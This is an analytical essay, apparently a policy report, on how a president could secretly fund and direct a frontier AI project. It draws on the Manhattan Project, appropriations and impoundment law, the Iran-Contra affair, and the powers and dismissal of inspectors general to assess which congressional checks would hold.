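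### Two billion dollars for the atomic bomb

Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing it. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, but that was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. President Roosevelt started it with money that he and his science advisers controlled. As costs rose, the War Department put them in broad army accounts such as "Expediting Production".

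By early 1944 the atomic bomb project had grown too expensive to fund secretly without help from congressional leaders. On February 18 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush told House leaders Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin about the bomb. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. By then the Army had been running the project for nearly two years and had built much of its main plants. The leaders agreed to get the money through without a debate. In May 1945, two months before the first test, five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, including Albert Engel, who had been pressing the War Department to explain the spending.

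Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out earlier. He led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in June 1943 he asked Stimson about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson said he was one of only two or three people in the world who knew about it, and Truman dropped the matter. Truman tried again in March 1944, but Stimson refused and called him "a nuisance" in his diary. Truman got a full briefing only on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

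The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a few cooperative leaders can get a very large secret program through Congress, but weaker evidence that a president could do this against Congress's wishes. Nearly every legislator supported the war, and Truman chose to trust Stimson even though he had the power to investigate. Engel was more stubborn than Truman and was allowed to see the factory.

### What a frontier AI project costs

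The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A run in late 2026 would therefore cost roughly $1 billion, or about 1% of the intelligence budget for fiscal 2025. Developers also need computing power for experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on work other than final training runs. A program that spent that much could still fit inside the $16.4 billion increase in the military intelligence request.

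A large data centre is much harder to hide in the budget. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that one gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, at least half of what the intelligence programs received in fiscal 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the whole defence budget at nearly $1.1 trillion, but appropriators would still notice a new item of $50 billion or more. A president who wanted a government-owned facility to rival the largest private ones would probably need the knowing support of at least the senior appropriators in both chambers.

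But companies are already building such facilities. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $650 billion that year, much of it in AI infrastructure. This is the largest difference from the Manhattan Project, whose factories nobody would have built without government money. A president who wants a frontier model today needs to gain control over how a company uses its computers, but doesn't need to pay for them.

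### Paying for it without a new appropriation

The cheapest arrangement for the president would be to let a company spend its own capital on its own model and follow the White House's directions. The main laws on federal money would hardly apply:

- The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, to commit money before Congress appropriates it, or to accept voluntary services except in emergencies.
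- The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, where they cannot spend it unless Congress has authorised them to.
- The purpose statute limits each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it.

If the company spends the money itself, officials receive no money to deposit and make no commitment that needs an appropriation. Despite the ban on voluntary services, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lets agencies accept free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for payment. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their models for a dollar.

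This independence from Congress would have drawbacks for the president. The government ordinarily could not classify the work if the company kept full control of the project, and the company's engineers could talk about it. Taking enough control to make the project secret would make it harder to claim that no government program existed. Shareholders could also object if executives spent billions on the president's priorities with no prospect of a return.

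A president could also use existing contracts for a secret AI project. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it can already order up to $9 billion of cloud computing from four companies through 2028. These figures are ceilings, and the department must still pay for each order from an account that Congress has funded for that kind of work. But a broad research account can pay for almost any AI work. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), in the *Washington University Law Review*, points out that appropriations law allows very broad delegations to the executive without meaningful limits, and often escapes judicial review.

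The Defense Department can also move several billion dollars a year between its accounts for unforeseen needs, if it notifies Congress and Congress has not already refused to fund the item. In 2019 President Trump asked for $5.7 billion for a border wall, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion. The department then transferred another $2.5 billion for the wall. Environmental groups persuaded lower courts that the transfer was illegal, but the Supreme Court let the spending continue during the lawsuit because the groups probably had no right to bring that claim. A transfer to a secret AI project might have no outside opponents, because people living nearby would not know what the money was for.

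Partnerships with the Energy Department further reduce the need for appropriations. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers. The government would host them, the companies would supply machines and capital, and both would use the computing power. Under research agreements with companies, a national laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not cash. These arrangements are useful for ordinary science, and the department's Genesis Mission relies on similar ones. They would also let officials run a large project whose cost to taxpayers appeared mostly as electricity, buildings and salaries.

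Donors could also pay. Agencies need permission from Congress to accept gifts, but the energy secretary already has general authority to accept them for the department's work and can spend the money without a new vote. Companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir have given money for Trump's White House ballroom, so large technology companies will apparently pay for projects a president values. A donor-funded project can also attract public money. In June 2026 senators suspected that the administration had moved $352 million from Secret Service personnel and training to the ballroom, according to a log of spending disputes by the Substack writer fedbudgetguy.

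Foreign investors might offer more. In September 2025 Japan agreed to finance up to $550 billion of projects in the United States, including in AI, and to let Trump choose them. If Japan refuses to fund one of his choices, he can raise tariffs. Money invested in a private company under this agreement doesn't have to pass through the Treasury. A federal committee screens foreign investments for security risks, but the president makes the final decision, so the screening limits investors but not him. If an intelligence agency received foreign money directly, it would have to report the activities that money funded. Congress added that rule in 1991, after Reagan's officials used foreign donations and arms-sale profits in the Iran-Contra affair.

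Officials who break the Antideficiency Act can lose their jobs and, if they do it knowingly and wilfully, go to prison for up to two years. This deters career budget officers, who have to sign for the money. But only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it has apparently never done so in the more than 100 years the act has existed. A president could also pardon the offenders.

### The spending disputes of 2025 and 2026

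Recent spending disputes have mostly been about impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. A president who wanted to capture an AI project would more often need to find money for something Congress had not approved. The impoundment cases are still useful evidence because they show who can enforce spending laws against a president who disputes them.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president propose cancelling funds and withhold them for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. In August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, a manoeuvre known as a pocket rescission. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* describes both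 readings of the law. GAO argues that officials must release funds in time for agencies to spend them. The White House budget office replies that the act allows 45 days of withholding and does not expressly forbid a proposal near the end of the year. GAO has the better argument, because under the budget office's reading a president could cancel any expiring appropriation by waiting until late summer.

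The money was not spent, despite the better argument for spending it. On August 13 a federal appeals court ruled that only GAO, not the groups that had lost funding, could sue over such withholding, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The panel later amended its opinion, and a trial judge again ordered the administration to release the aid. In September the Supreme Court blocked that order, saying the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the act ruled out the groups' lawsuit, CBS News reported. The Court called this a preliminary view, not a final ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid*, but the money expired a few days later.

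Trump repeated the tactic on September 25, 2026, with more than $800 million of domestic spending. Five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was out of session until after the November election (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, 2026). Four days later, GAO told congressional leaders in a letter, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. The National Urban League and local housing groups sued, and a judge temporarily stopped $56 million for housing support from expiring, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026). These plaintiffs may do better than those in 2025, when the Supreme Court gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, because this spending is domestic. A government lawyer defending a secret AI project,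 however, would certainly invoke national security.

GAO can sue when the government illegally withholds money, but it has done so only once, in 1975, and that case ended when the government released the money. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* reported that GAO found repeated violations in 2025. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, retired that December. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in October 2026 that the acting head "understandably is wary of suing the administration" without direct approval from Congress. Trump has since nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO. Ueland is the deputy director of the White House budget office, whose decisions GAO has been criticising. *Ueland’s GAO nomination puts Congress’s power of the purse to the test* (Lockwood-Shabat, 2026) urges senators to ask him whether he would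 keep GAO independent.

GAO's power to sue also covers only money that a president withholds. If officials spent money on an AI project without Congress's approval, GAO could report a violation of the Antideficiency Act but could not sue them under the impoundment law. A president could also use impoundment to weaken outside supervision of the project. For example, if Congress funded independent safety tests, the White House could delay that money until it expired.

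Another dispute from September 2026 is a closer parallel. House Democrats accused the Defense Department of signing an agreement, without notifying Congress, that could give it access to billions of dollars meant for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. They demanded that the department cancel it. They could object because they had found out about the agreement. If an agency moved money into a classified AI program in the same way, only the few people in Congress with access to the program's annex could trace it.

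## The Iran-Contra affair

In the mid-1980s, officials working for President Ronald Reagan armed a rebel army after Congress had cut off its funding, and sold missiles to Iran without telling Congress. They faced a spending ban, reporting laws, direct questions from committees and eventually a criminal prosecutor. The affair is probably the best evidence of how well such checks work when White House officials want to escape them, because two long inquiries recorded what happened. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) held televised hearings and reported within a year. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel a court appointed to prosecute any crimes, continued his investigation until 1993.

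### The Boland Amendments

The contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA had supported them since 1981. In late 1982 Congress forbade the CIA to spend money "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government, in the first of several provisions named after Representative Edward Boland. A year later Congress capped contra aid at $24 million for fiscal 1984. The contras lost more support in Congress in spring 1984, after news came out that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbours.

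Reagan signed the strictest Boland Amendment on October 12, 1984. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from spending available funds to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly.

Reagan had told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the contras together "body and soul". McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, which normally advised the president and did not run operations. *Iran/contra*, the factual part of Independent Counsel Walsh's final report, describes how the CIA and the Defense Department withdrew many of their people from Central America, and how North took over with encouragement from CIA director William Casey.

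Defenders of the operation argued that the NSC was not "involved in intelligence activities", so the ban did not cover its staff. Bretton Sciaroni, the lawyer for a White House board meant to look for illegal intelligence activities, endorsed this view in September 1985. The argument had some basis, since the amendment did not name the NSC, but it was weak. Reagan's own 1981 executive order on intelligence had made the NSC the highest body guiding intelligence work, and North was doing the job that Congress had told the CIA to stop. When congressional committees asked what the staff were doing, the White House denied the activities instead of arguing that the ban did not apply.

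### Foreign money and false answers

By May 1984 McFarlane had persuaded Saudi Arabia to give the contras $1 million a month. On June 25 Reagan and his senior advisers discussed asking other countries to fund the contras, and Secretary of State George Shultz warned that this might be an "impeachable offense". They agreed to wait for the attorney general's opinion. McFarlane attended the meeting but did not mention the Saudi money. The next day the attorney general, William French Smith, said such talks would be legal if the countries spent their own funds and the United States did not pay them back.

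Officials had secretly raised $34 million from foreign governments by early 1986, including $32 million from Saudi Arabia. American donors contributed another $2.7 million. The contras controlled the money until mid-1985, when North took charge of it together with Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Secord's business partner Albert Hakim. Their network of companies and Swiss bank accounts, which they called the Enterprise, had its own aircraft, pilots, airfield and ship. More than $47 million passed through its accounts, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*.

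Smith's condition was hard to meet, because countries that help a president usually want something in return. Secord, who had once managed foreign military sales for the Air Force, told the committees that "where there is a quid, there is a quo." In February 1985 Reagan approved a plan to speed up aid to Honduras if it let the contras keep their bases there.

In August 1985, the chairs of the House intelligence committee and a foreign affairs subcommittee wrote to McFarlane to ask about press reports on North. McFarlane's staff searched the files and found several memoranda by North suggesting that the reports were true. McFarlane and North considered altering the memoranda, but McFarlane withheld them instead and sent the committees a series of letters denying everything. North told a CIA official, "Bud McFarlane just perjured himself for me."

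A year later, the House intelligence committee questioned North in person. He told 11 of its members that he had not raised money for the contras or given them military advice. The members were satisfied, and a resolution demanding documents from the president did not pass. John Poindexter, who had replaced McFarlane as national security adviser, wrote "Well done" to North. The members had asked the right questions and were entitled to the answers, but they relied on the word of the people they were investigating.

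### Missiles for hostages

In summer 1985 Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran, which might use its influence in Lebanon to free seven American hostages. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran and officially considered it a sponsor of terrorism. Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected repeatedly, but Reagan approved the sales without signing a finding or telling Congress.

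| Date | Weapons delivered to Iran | Hostage released |
|---|---|---|
| **August and September 1985** | 504 TOW anti-tank missiles, from Israel | Benjamin Weir |
| **November 1985** | 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, of 80 planned | None |
| **February 1986** | 1,000 TOWs | None |
| **May to August 1986** | HAWK spare parts | Lawrence Jenco |
| **October 1986** | 500 TOWs | David Jacobsen |

Kidnappers in Beirut seized two more Americans in September 1986, so the trade did little to reduce the number of hostages.

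When a European country refused to let the Israeli plane carrying the November shipment land, North turned to the CIA, which flew the missiles to Tehran on an airline it secretly owned. This was a covert action, so the law required a presidential finding. Reagan signed one on December 5, 1985. In it he approved what the CIA had already done, described a plain exchange of arms for hostages, and directed officials not to notify Congress. Poindexter destroyed the signed copy on November 21, 1986, because he thought it would embarrass the president.

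Officials also arranged the sales to avoid other reporting laws. McFarlane told North to keep each order of replacement missiles for Israel under $14 million, because he believed the government would have to report anything larger to Congress. In January 1986 lawyers saw that further sales through Israel could raise the same problem. They changed the route so that the Defense Department would sell missiles to the CIA, which would pass them to Secord to deliver to Iran. Reagan authorised this in a finding on January 17 and again ordered that Congress not be told. The attorney general, by then Edwin Meese, approved.

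The law at the time let a president delay notice of a covert action but required a report "in a timely fashion". After ten months, Reagan still had not reported the arms sales to Iran. On December 17, 1986, when the sales were already public, Charles Cooper of the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the phrase gave the president almost complete discretion over when to report. Cooper reasoned that the Constitution puts the president in charge of diplomacy, which sometimes depends on secrecy. On that reading, a president could keep a covert action secret for as long as he believed secrecy was necessary. The congressional committees recommended a 48-hour limit on delaying notice, but Congress left it out of its 1991 reform.

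The new route also let North overcharge Iran. The Defense Department sold each TOW for $3,700, and the Iranians were willing to pay $10,000. The Enterprise made more than $6 million on the February sales and more than $8 million on the spare parts. North sent some of the profit to the contras, with Poindexter's approval, and much of the rest stayed in the Enterprise's accounts. Poindexter testified that he never told Reagan about this "diversion".

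### A downed plane and a Lebanese magazine

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's cargo planes. The only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors that he worked for the CIA, and documents in the wreckage linked the flight to Americans at an air base in El Salvador. Administration officials assured Congress that the government had nothing to do with the flight. Congress then released $100 million in new contra aid on October 17.

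On November 3, the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* reported that McFarlane had travelled to Tehran that May, and the speaker of Iran's parliament confirmed it the next day. As the administration struggled to produce a consistent account, Meese began an inquiry, and North shredded many documents. On November 22, Justice Department lawyers found a memorandum North had missed, which described how profits from the arms sales to Iran could fund the contras. Meese announced the diversion three days later.

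None of the officials or legislators responsible for oversight had uncovered either operation. The CIA's inspector general was not independent at the time, and the congressional committees thought his office lacked the staff, resources or tenacity to find key facts even after the operations were exposed. Meese's lawyers did find the memorandum, but Walsh judged Meese's inquiry to be mostly damage control. Meese interviewed senior officials without taking notes and did not secure the NSC's files even after he learned of the diversion.

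The contra operation was not very secret abroad. North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about it. The governments that paid for it also knew. North and Poindexter cited the danger of leaks, but their secrecy mainly kept the facts from Congress, most Americans and parts of Reagan's cabinet.

### How secrecy weakened the prosecutions

In March 1988 a grand jury indicted North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim. The most important charge, Count One, was a conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceitfully running a covert war that Congress had forbidden. Count Two charged the diversion as theft of government money. The Boland Amendment carried no criminal penalty, but Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that deceiving Congress to get around such a law could be a crime. The Justice Department had filed a brief supporting North on that question, a step Gesell called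 "unprecedented", according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy*.

A trial on those charges would involve many secrets. Congress had passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless the government drops the case. The act works roughly as follows:

1. Prosecutors give the defence the documents it is entitled to see. They can ask the judge for permission to delete classified details or provide summaries.
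2. The defendant gives notice of the classified information he expects to reveal at trial.
3. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one, which of it the defence may use.
4. The government can offer a substitute, such as a summary or a written admission of the facts. The judge accepts it if the defendant could make substantially the same case with it.
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can file an affidavit forbidding disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges affected, or chooses a milder remedy such as excluding a witness's testimony.

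The attorney general's decision in the final step does not have to meet any stated standard, and no court can review its substance, an arrangement criticized in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*. The arrangement makes sense when the attorney general is also the prosecutor and can weigh the case against the need to protect the secrets, but Walsh controlled only the case.

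North gave notice under the act that he might use thousands of pages, without explaining why he needed them. Gesell eventually limited him to 300 classified documents. In *U.S. v. North*, Gesell (1989) ruled on how North could use these documents, which filled two large boxes. But he found that North was entitled to some material on the agencies' "drop-dead" list of secrets they would not release even to save the prosecution. The disputed items included the names of Latin American countries that had helped the contras, and intelligence reports about the arms sales.

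Walsh sent the attorney general, Richard Thornburgh, a collection of press reports and a book to show that the information was already public. On December 21, 1988, senior officials met in the White House and refused to release the information. They included Shultz and Colin Powell, the national security adviser, according to Time's *Giving In to Graymail*. Walsh later established that both men had known about the 1985 arms shipments. Nobody outside the administration could overrule the officials, though this does not prove that the two men acted to protect themselves.

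Walsh then offered to drop Counts One and Two, to which the intelligence reports were relevant. In return, the Justice and State departments tacitly agreed to let him use the country names, which he needed for many of the remaining charges. Gesell dismissed the two counts on January 13, 1989. Time predicted that the dismissal would spare Reagan and his vice president, George H. W. Bush, from testifying.

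Walsh charged Joseph Fernandez, who had run the CIA's station in Costa Rica, with lying to investigators about his part in supplying the contras. Judge Claude Hilton ruled that certain secrets were essential to the defence. In November 1989 Thornburgh forbade their disclosure, and Hilton dismissed the case. No attorney general had ended a prosecution this way before. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a trial would have revealed that the CIA knew a great deal about North's operation. Walsh again believed that the critical facts were public, and asked to see President Bush, who referred him back to Thornburgh.

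Trials can go ahead even when they involve classified evidence. In North's trial on the remaining 12 charges, prosecutors replaced some of the most sensitive documents with a 42-page government admission about favours to Central American countries. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* reports that little classified information came out before the government had a chance to approve it.

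### Convictions, reversals and pardons

A jury convicted North in May 1989 of helping to obstruct Congress, destroying documents and accepting an illegal gift, and acquitted him on nine other counts. Another jury convicted Poindexter on five counts in April 1990. Appeals judges threw out both verdicts because of testimony the men had given Congress, not because of classified information. Congress had granted both men immunity in 1987 to make them testify at its televised hearings, so prosecutors could not use what they said against them. The judges found that prosecutors had not shown that trial witnesses were unaffected by the testimony.

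Reagan had proposed the immunity himself, saying it would clear him. Walsh warned the committees that immunity could ruin the prosecutions, as the Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation* recounts. The committees wanted the facts quickly so that the scandal would not hang over the presidency.

Walsh charged 14 people. Juries convicted four, and another seven pleaded guilty. Only Thomas Clines, who bought arms for the Enterprise and had hidden income from the tax authorities, went to prison. Walsh found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law.

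President Bush pardoned Weinberger on December 24, 1992, less than two weeks before Weinberger was due to stand trial for perjury and false statements. He also pardoned McFarlane, Elliott Abrams of the State Department, and the CIA officials Clair George, Alan Fiers and Duane Clarridge. Weinberger's lawyers had planned to call Bush as a witness, and Walsh had just learned that Bush had withheld a diary from investigators. Fiasco's podcast *Iran Contra* (2025) concludes that Bush issued the pardons to avoid testifying. Bush said that the six had acted out of patriotism and that Walsh was criminalising policy differences.

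### Who was to blame

The majority on the congressional committees wrote that "a small group of senior officials believed that they alone knew what was right" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair*, 1987). They called the group a "cabal of the zealots" but held Reagan ultimately responsible. Walsh later reviewed years of withheld notes and rejected the idea of a cabal. He concluded that North and Poindexter had carried out Reagan's policies with the knowledge and support of senior officials at several agencies.

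Walsh had better evidence on who knew what, but the two accounts are compatible on the diversion. Neither inquiry could prove that Reagan had approved it. Reagan had set the goals and shown little interest in the legal limits, and his staff felt free to go further than he may have known.

Eight Republicans on the committees, including Representative Dick Cheney, dissented. They considered the affair a set of mistakes rather than a constitutional crisis, and argued that Congress had intruded on the president's power over foreign policy. In their minority report, which the National Security Archive has published, they blamed many of the mistakes on "political guerrilla warfare" between the branches and traced the secrecy to a "legitimate fear of leaks". Cheney still held these views as vice president. In December 2005, while defending the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance,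 he told reporters to read the report.

The dissenters' criticism of Congress had some merit, since Congress changed the rules on contra aid almost every year. The fear of leaks is a much weaker excuse, because the law already allowed Reagan to tell only the Gang of Eight about an especially sensitive covert action, and he told none of them. He had also signed the Boland Amendment into law. If he thought it was unconstitutional, he could have argued that openly.

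### Comparison with a secret AI project

A president who wanted to direct a frontier AI project in secret could copy North's method of moving the work to people the law did not clearly cover. North had to raise money and buy aircraft, which a president working through an AI company would not need to do. The 1991 rules on findings would not prevent this, because they do not cover training a model.

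Committees would still depend on honest answers. Members could not tell that North was lying about his help for the contras, and they would find it harder to detect a lie about what a model can do or who gives it instructions. However, a company developing a frontier model would probably keep records in several places, so one official shredding documents, as North did, could not destroy them all.

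The affair came to light in ways that a secret AI project might avoid. The contra operation had to fly planes over hostile territory, and the Iran sales involved foreign officials and financiers who were owed money, who had reasons to talk. Engineers can develop and run an AI model inside guarded buildings in the United States. Those engineers might expose the project, and at first a frontier project would probably need more skilled staff than the Enterprise's supply operation, which had just over 20 full-time employees. But if the model took over much of the work, the president would need fewer people and could choose them for their loyalty.

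Prosecuting a similar abuse of a secret AI project would be harder than prosecuting Iran-Contra was for Walsh. The independent counsel law expired in 1999, so the attorney general would now normally choose the prosecutor as well as decide whether classified evidence could be disclosed at trial. A president can still pardon subordinates, and a former president has broad immunity for official acts. Walsh could at least point out that newspapers had already reported information Thornburgh refused to release. A prosecutor who needed to show a jury what a classified model could do might have no such reports to cite, and the attorney general could plausibly claim that the evidence was too dangerous to reveal.

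## Inspectors general and the president's power to remove them

During the Iran-Contra affair, the CIA's inspector general was an agency official appointed by the CIA's director. In 1989 Congress made the post a presidential appointment subject to Senate confirmation. It had already created similar posts at most large agencies, beginning with the Inspector General Act of 1978, a response to Watergate. Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, found that the CIA's new inspector general had more autonomy than the old one but less than those at other agencies.

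### How an inspector general works

In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for the intelligence community, who covers programs under the director of national intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* requires the president to choose the inspector general without regard to political affiliation, on the basis of integrity, experience in intelligence or national security, and ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigations. The inspector general works under the director's "general supervision" but decides what to investigate.

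The inspector general may question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, and has direct access to all records of the programs the office covers. A record's classification level or compartment is not by itself sufficient reason to withhold it. An engineer who refuses to cooperate can be fired, and the engineer's company can lose its contract. The inspector general can also subpoena documents and data from companies and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but cannot subpoena a government agency.

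In the intelligence community, most of an inspector general's reports reach Congress through the director:

- Twice a year the inspector general summarises the office's work, and certifies whether it had full access to the information it needed. The director has 30 days to send the summary to the intelligence committees.
- If the inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the director must hear about it immediately and pass the report on within seven days.
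- The inspector general reports straight to the committees about investigations of senior officials, unresolved disputes with the director, and failures to obtain important documents.

Direct reporting to Congress matters most in cases of executive capture, because the suspects would probably be senior officials. If the managers of a secret AI project refused to hand over the instructions they had given a model, the inspector general could tell the congressional committees without asking anyone's permission. But an inspector general can't order the managers to stop. The office can only recommend changes and refer possible crimes to the Justice Department.

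Inspectors general have used these powers successfully on very secret programs. John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began reviewing the agency's detention and interrogation program in January 2003, when few members of Congress knew about it. His May 2004 report found that interrogators had used waterboarding in ways that differed from what Justice Department lawyers had approved. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, later ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, which may have discouraged his successors from conducting similar reviews.

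### Halting or delaying an inquiry

Under the Inspector General Act, an agency's head normally may not block an investigation, but Congress made exceptions for several agencies that handle secrets. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the secretary of defense stop an audit or bar access to information when either involves intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary must decide that doing so is necessary to preserve national security interests. The Code gives the attorney general similar authority over the Justice Department's inspector general.

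| Who runs the AI project | Who can halt the inspector general | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense Department** | The secretary of defense | The inspector general's notice within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| **CIA** | The CIA's director | The director's reasons within 7 days |
| **An office under the director of national intelligence** | The director of national intelligence | The director's reasons within 7 days, and any comments from the inspector general |
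| **Energy Department** | Not the energy secretary, under the general rule | Not applicable |

If Jay Clayton had helped set up the project in his other job, running AI policy at the White House, he would decide as director of national intelligence whether someone could investigate his own work.

Officials have used these powers openly. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno held back an inspector general's report on claims linking the contras to cocaine trafficking. She cited law enforcement concerns and released the report that July. An official with something to hide might instead delay granting access, because Congress would hear about a formal halt.

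This happened with the warrantless surveillance program that worried Senator Rockefeller. The program began in October 2001, but the National Security Agency's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the conduct of the department's lawyers, tried to examine their part in approving the program. President George W. Bush refused its investigators the clearances they needed, so they closed the inquiry. They could reopen it only after a new attorney general took office in late 2007.

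That office was not an inspector general, but a president could try the same tactic against one. The law says only that compartments are not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to deny an inspector general access, so officials can look for another reason. It also leaves many security decisions about an inspector general's staff to others in the agency. After *Egan* and *Lee v. Garland*, an auditor who could not get a clearance would be unlikely to persuade a court to intervene.

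### Acting inspectors general

A president can also weaken an inspector general's office by choosing who runs it during a vacancy. In May 2020 President Trump named Stephen Akard, a political appointee who led another office at the State Department, as the department's acting inspector general. Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The first assistant now takes over unless the president picks another experienced member of an inspector general's office and gives Congress 30 days' notice with reasons.

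This stops presidents from bringing in an outsider, but they can still replace an acting inspector general who causes trouble. In 2025 Trump replaced the acting heads of three offices, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts.

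Acting inspectors general can still investigate senior officials and find fault with them. After a journalist published messages in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared plans for strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an investigation. Steven Stebbins, then the acting inspector general at the Defense Department, carried it out. Hegseth refused an interview and sent a written statement. Stebbins reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken department policy and created a risk to the operation. Stebbins would have found it harder to start an investigation into a project that Congress and the press didn't know about.

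### The dismissal of Michael Atkinson

Late on Friday, April 3, 2020, Trump told the intelligence committees that he would remove Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, in 30 days. He wrote that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson, who had forwarded the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump gave the 30 days' notice the law required, but the administration put Atkinson on leave immediately, so he could not work during that time.

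Congress changed the law in 2022 after Trump repeatedly cited only a loss of confidence when removing inspectors general, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. A president must now give Congress the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* show that Congress applied the same requirement to the CIA's inspector general.

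The reform also restricts the president's power to put an inspector general on leave during those 30 days. The president must first determine that the inspector general's presence at work poses a threat, such as danger to other people or the destruction of evidence. The list of threats ends with anything that might "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests". A president could probably claim that a secret AI project is such an interest, though he would have to explain his reasons in writing to the committees.

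### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reported that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies with inspectors general. Trump did not give Congress notice or case-specific reasons.

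Mass dismissals had a precedent in 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office and removed every inspector general he had inherited. He later reappointed some of them. But Congress did not require advance notice of removals until 2008.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Plaintiffs seeking reinstatement must show irreparable harm, and Reyes held that losing 30 days of work was not enough. If she reinstated them, Trump could give the required notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

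Her reasoning makes sense for the harm to the inspectors general, but the notice period also protects Congress. In 30 days, an inspector general who had found that officials were misusing a secret AI model could finish a report or warn the committees that someone was about to suppress it. Congress was not a plaintiff, so Reyes weighed only the harm to the careers of eight inspectors general. A president can therefore apparently break the notice rule and still get what he wanted, at the risk of having to pay the officials later. Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions.

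### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump claimed none of these. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limit on removal.

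Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of a more senior official. Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in dissent that this left the position of inferior officers and ordinary civil servants uncertain.

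The ruling changed little for inspectors general, because they never had the protection that Slaughter lost. A president could already dismiss them for any reason after giving notice. But the ruling makes stronger protection less likely. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have allowed presidents to remove inspectors general only for specified causes, and a president would now have a good argument that such a law was unconstitutional.

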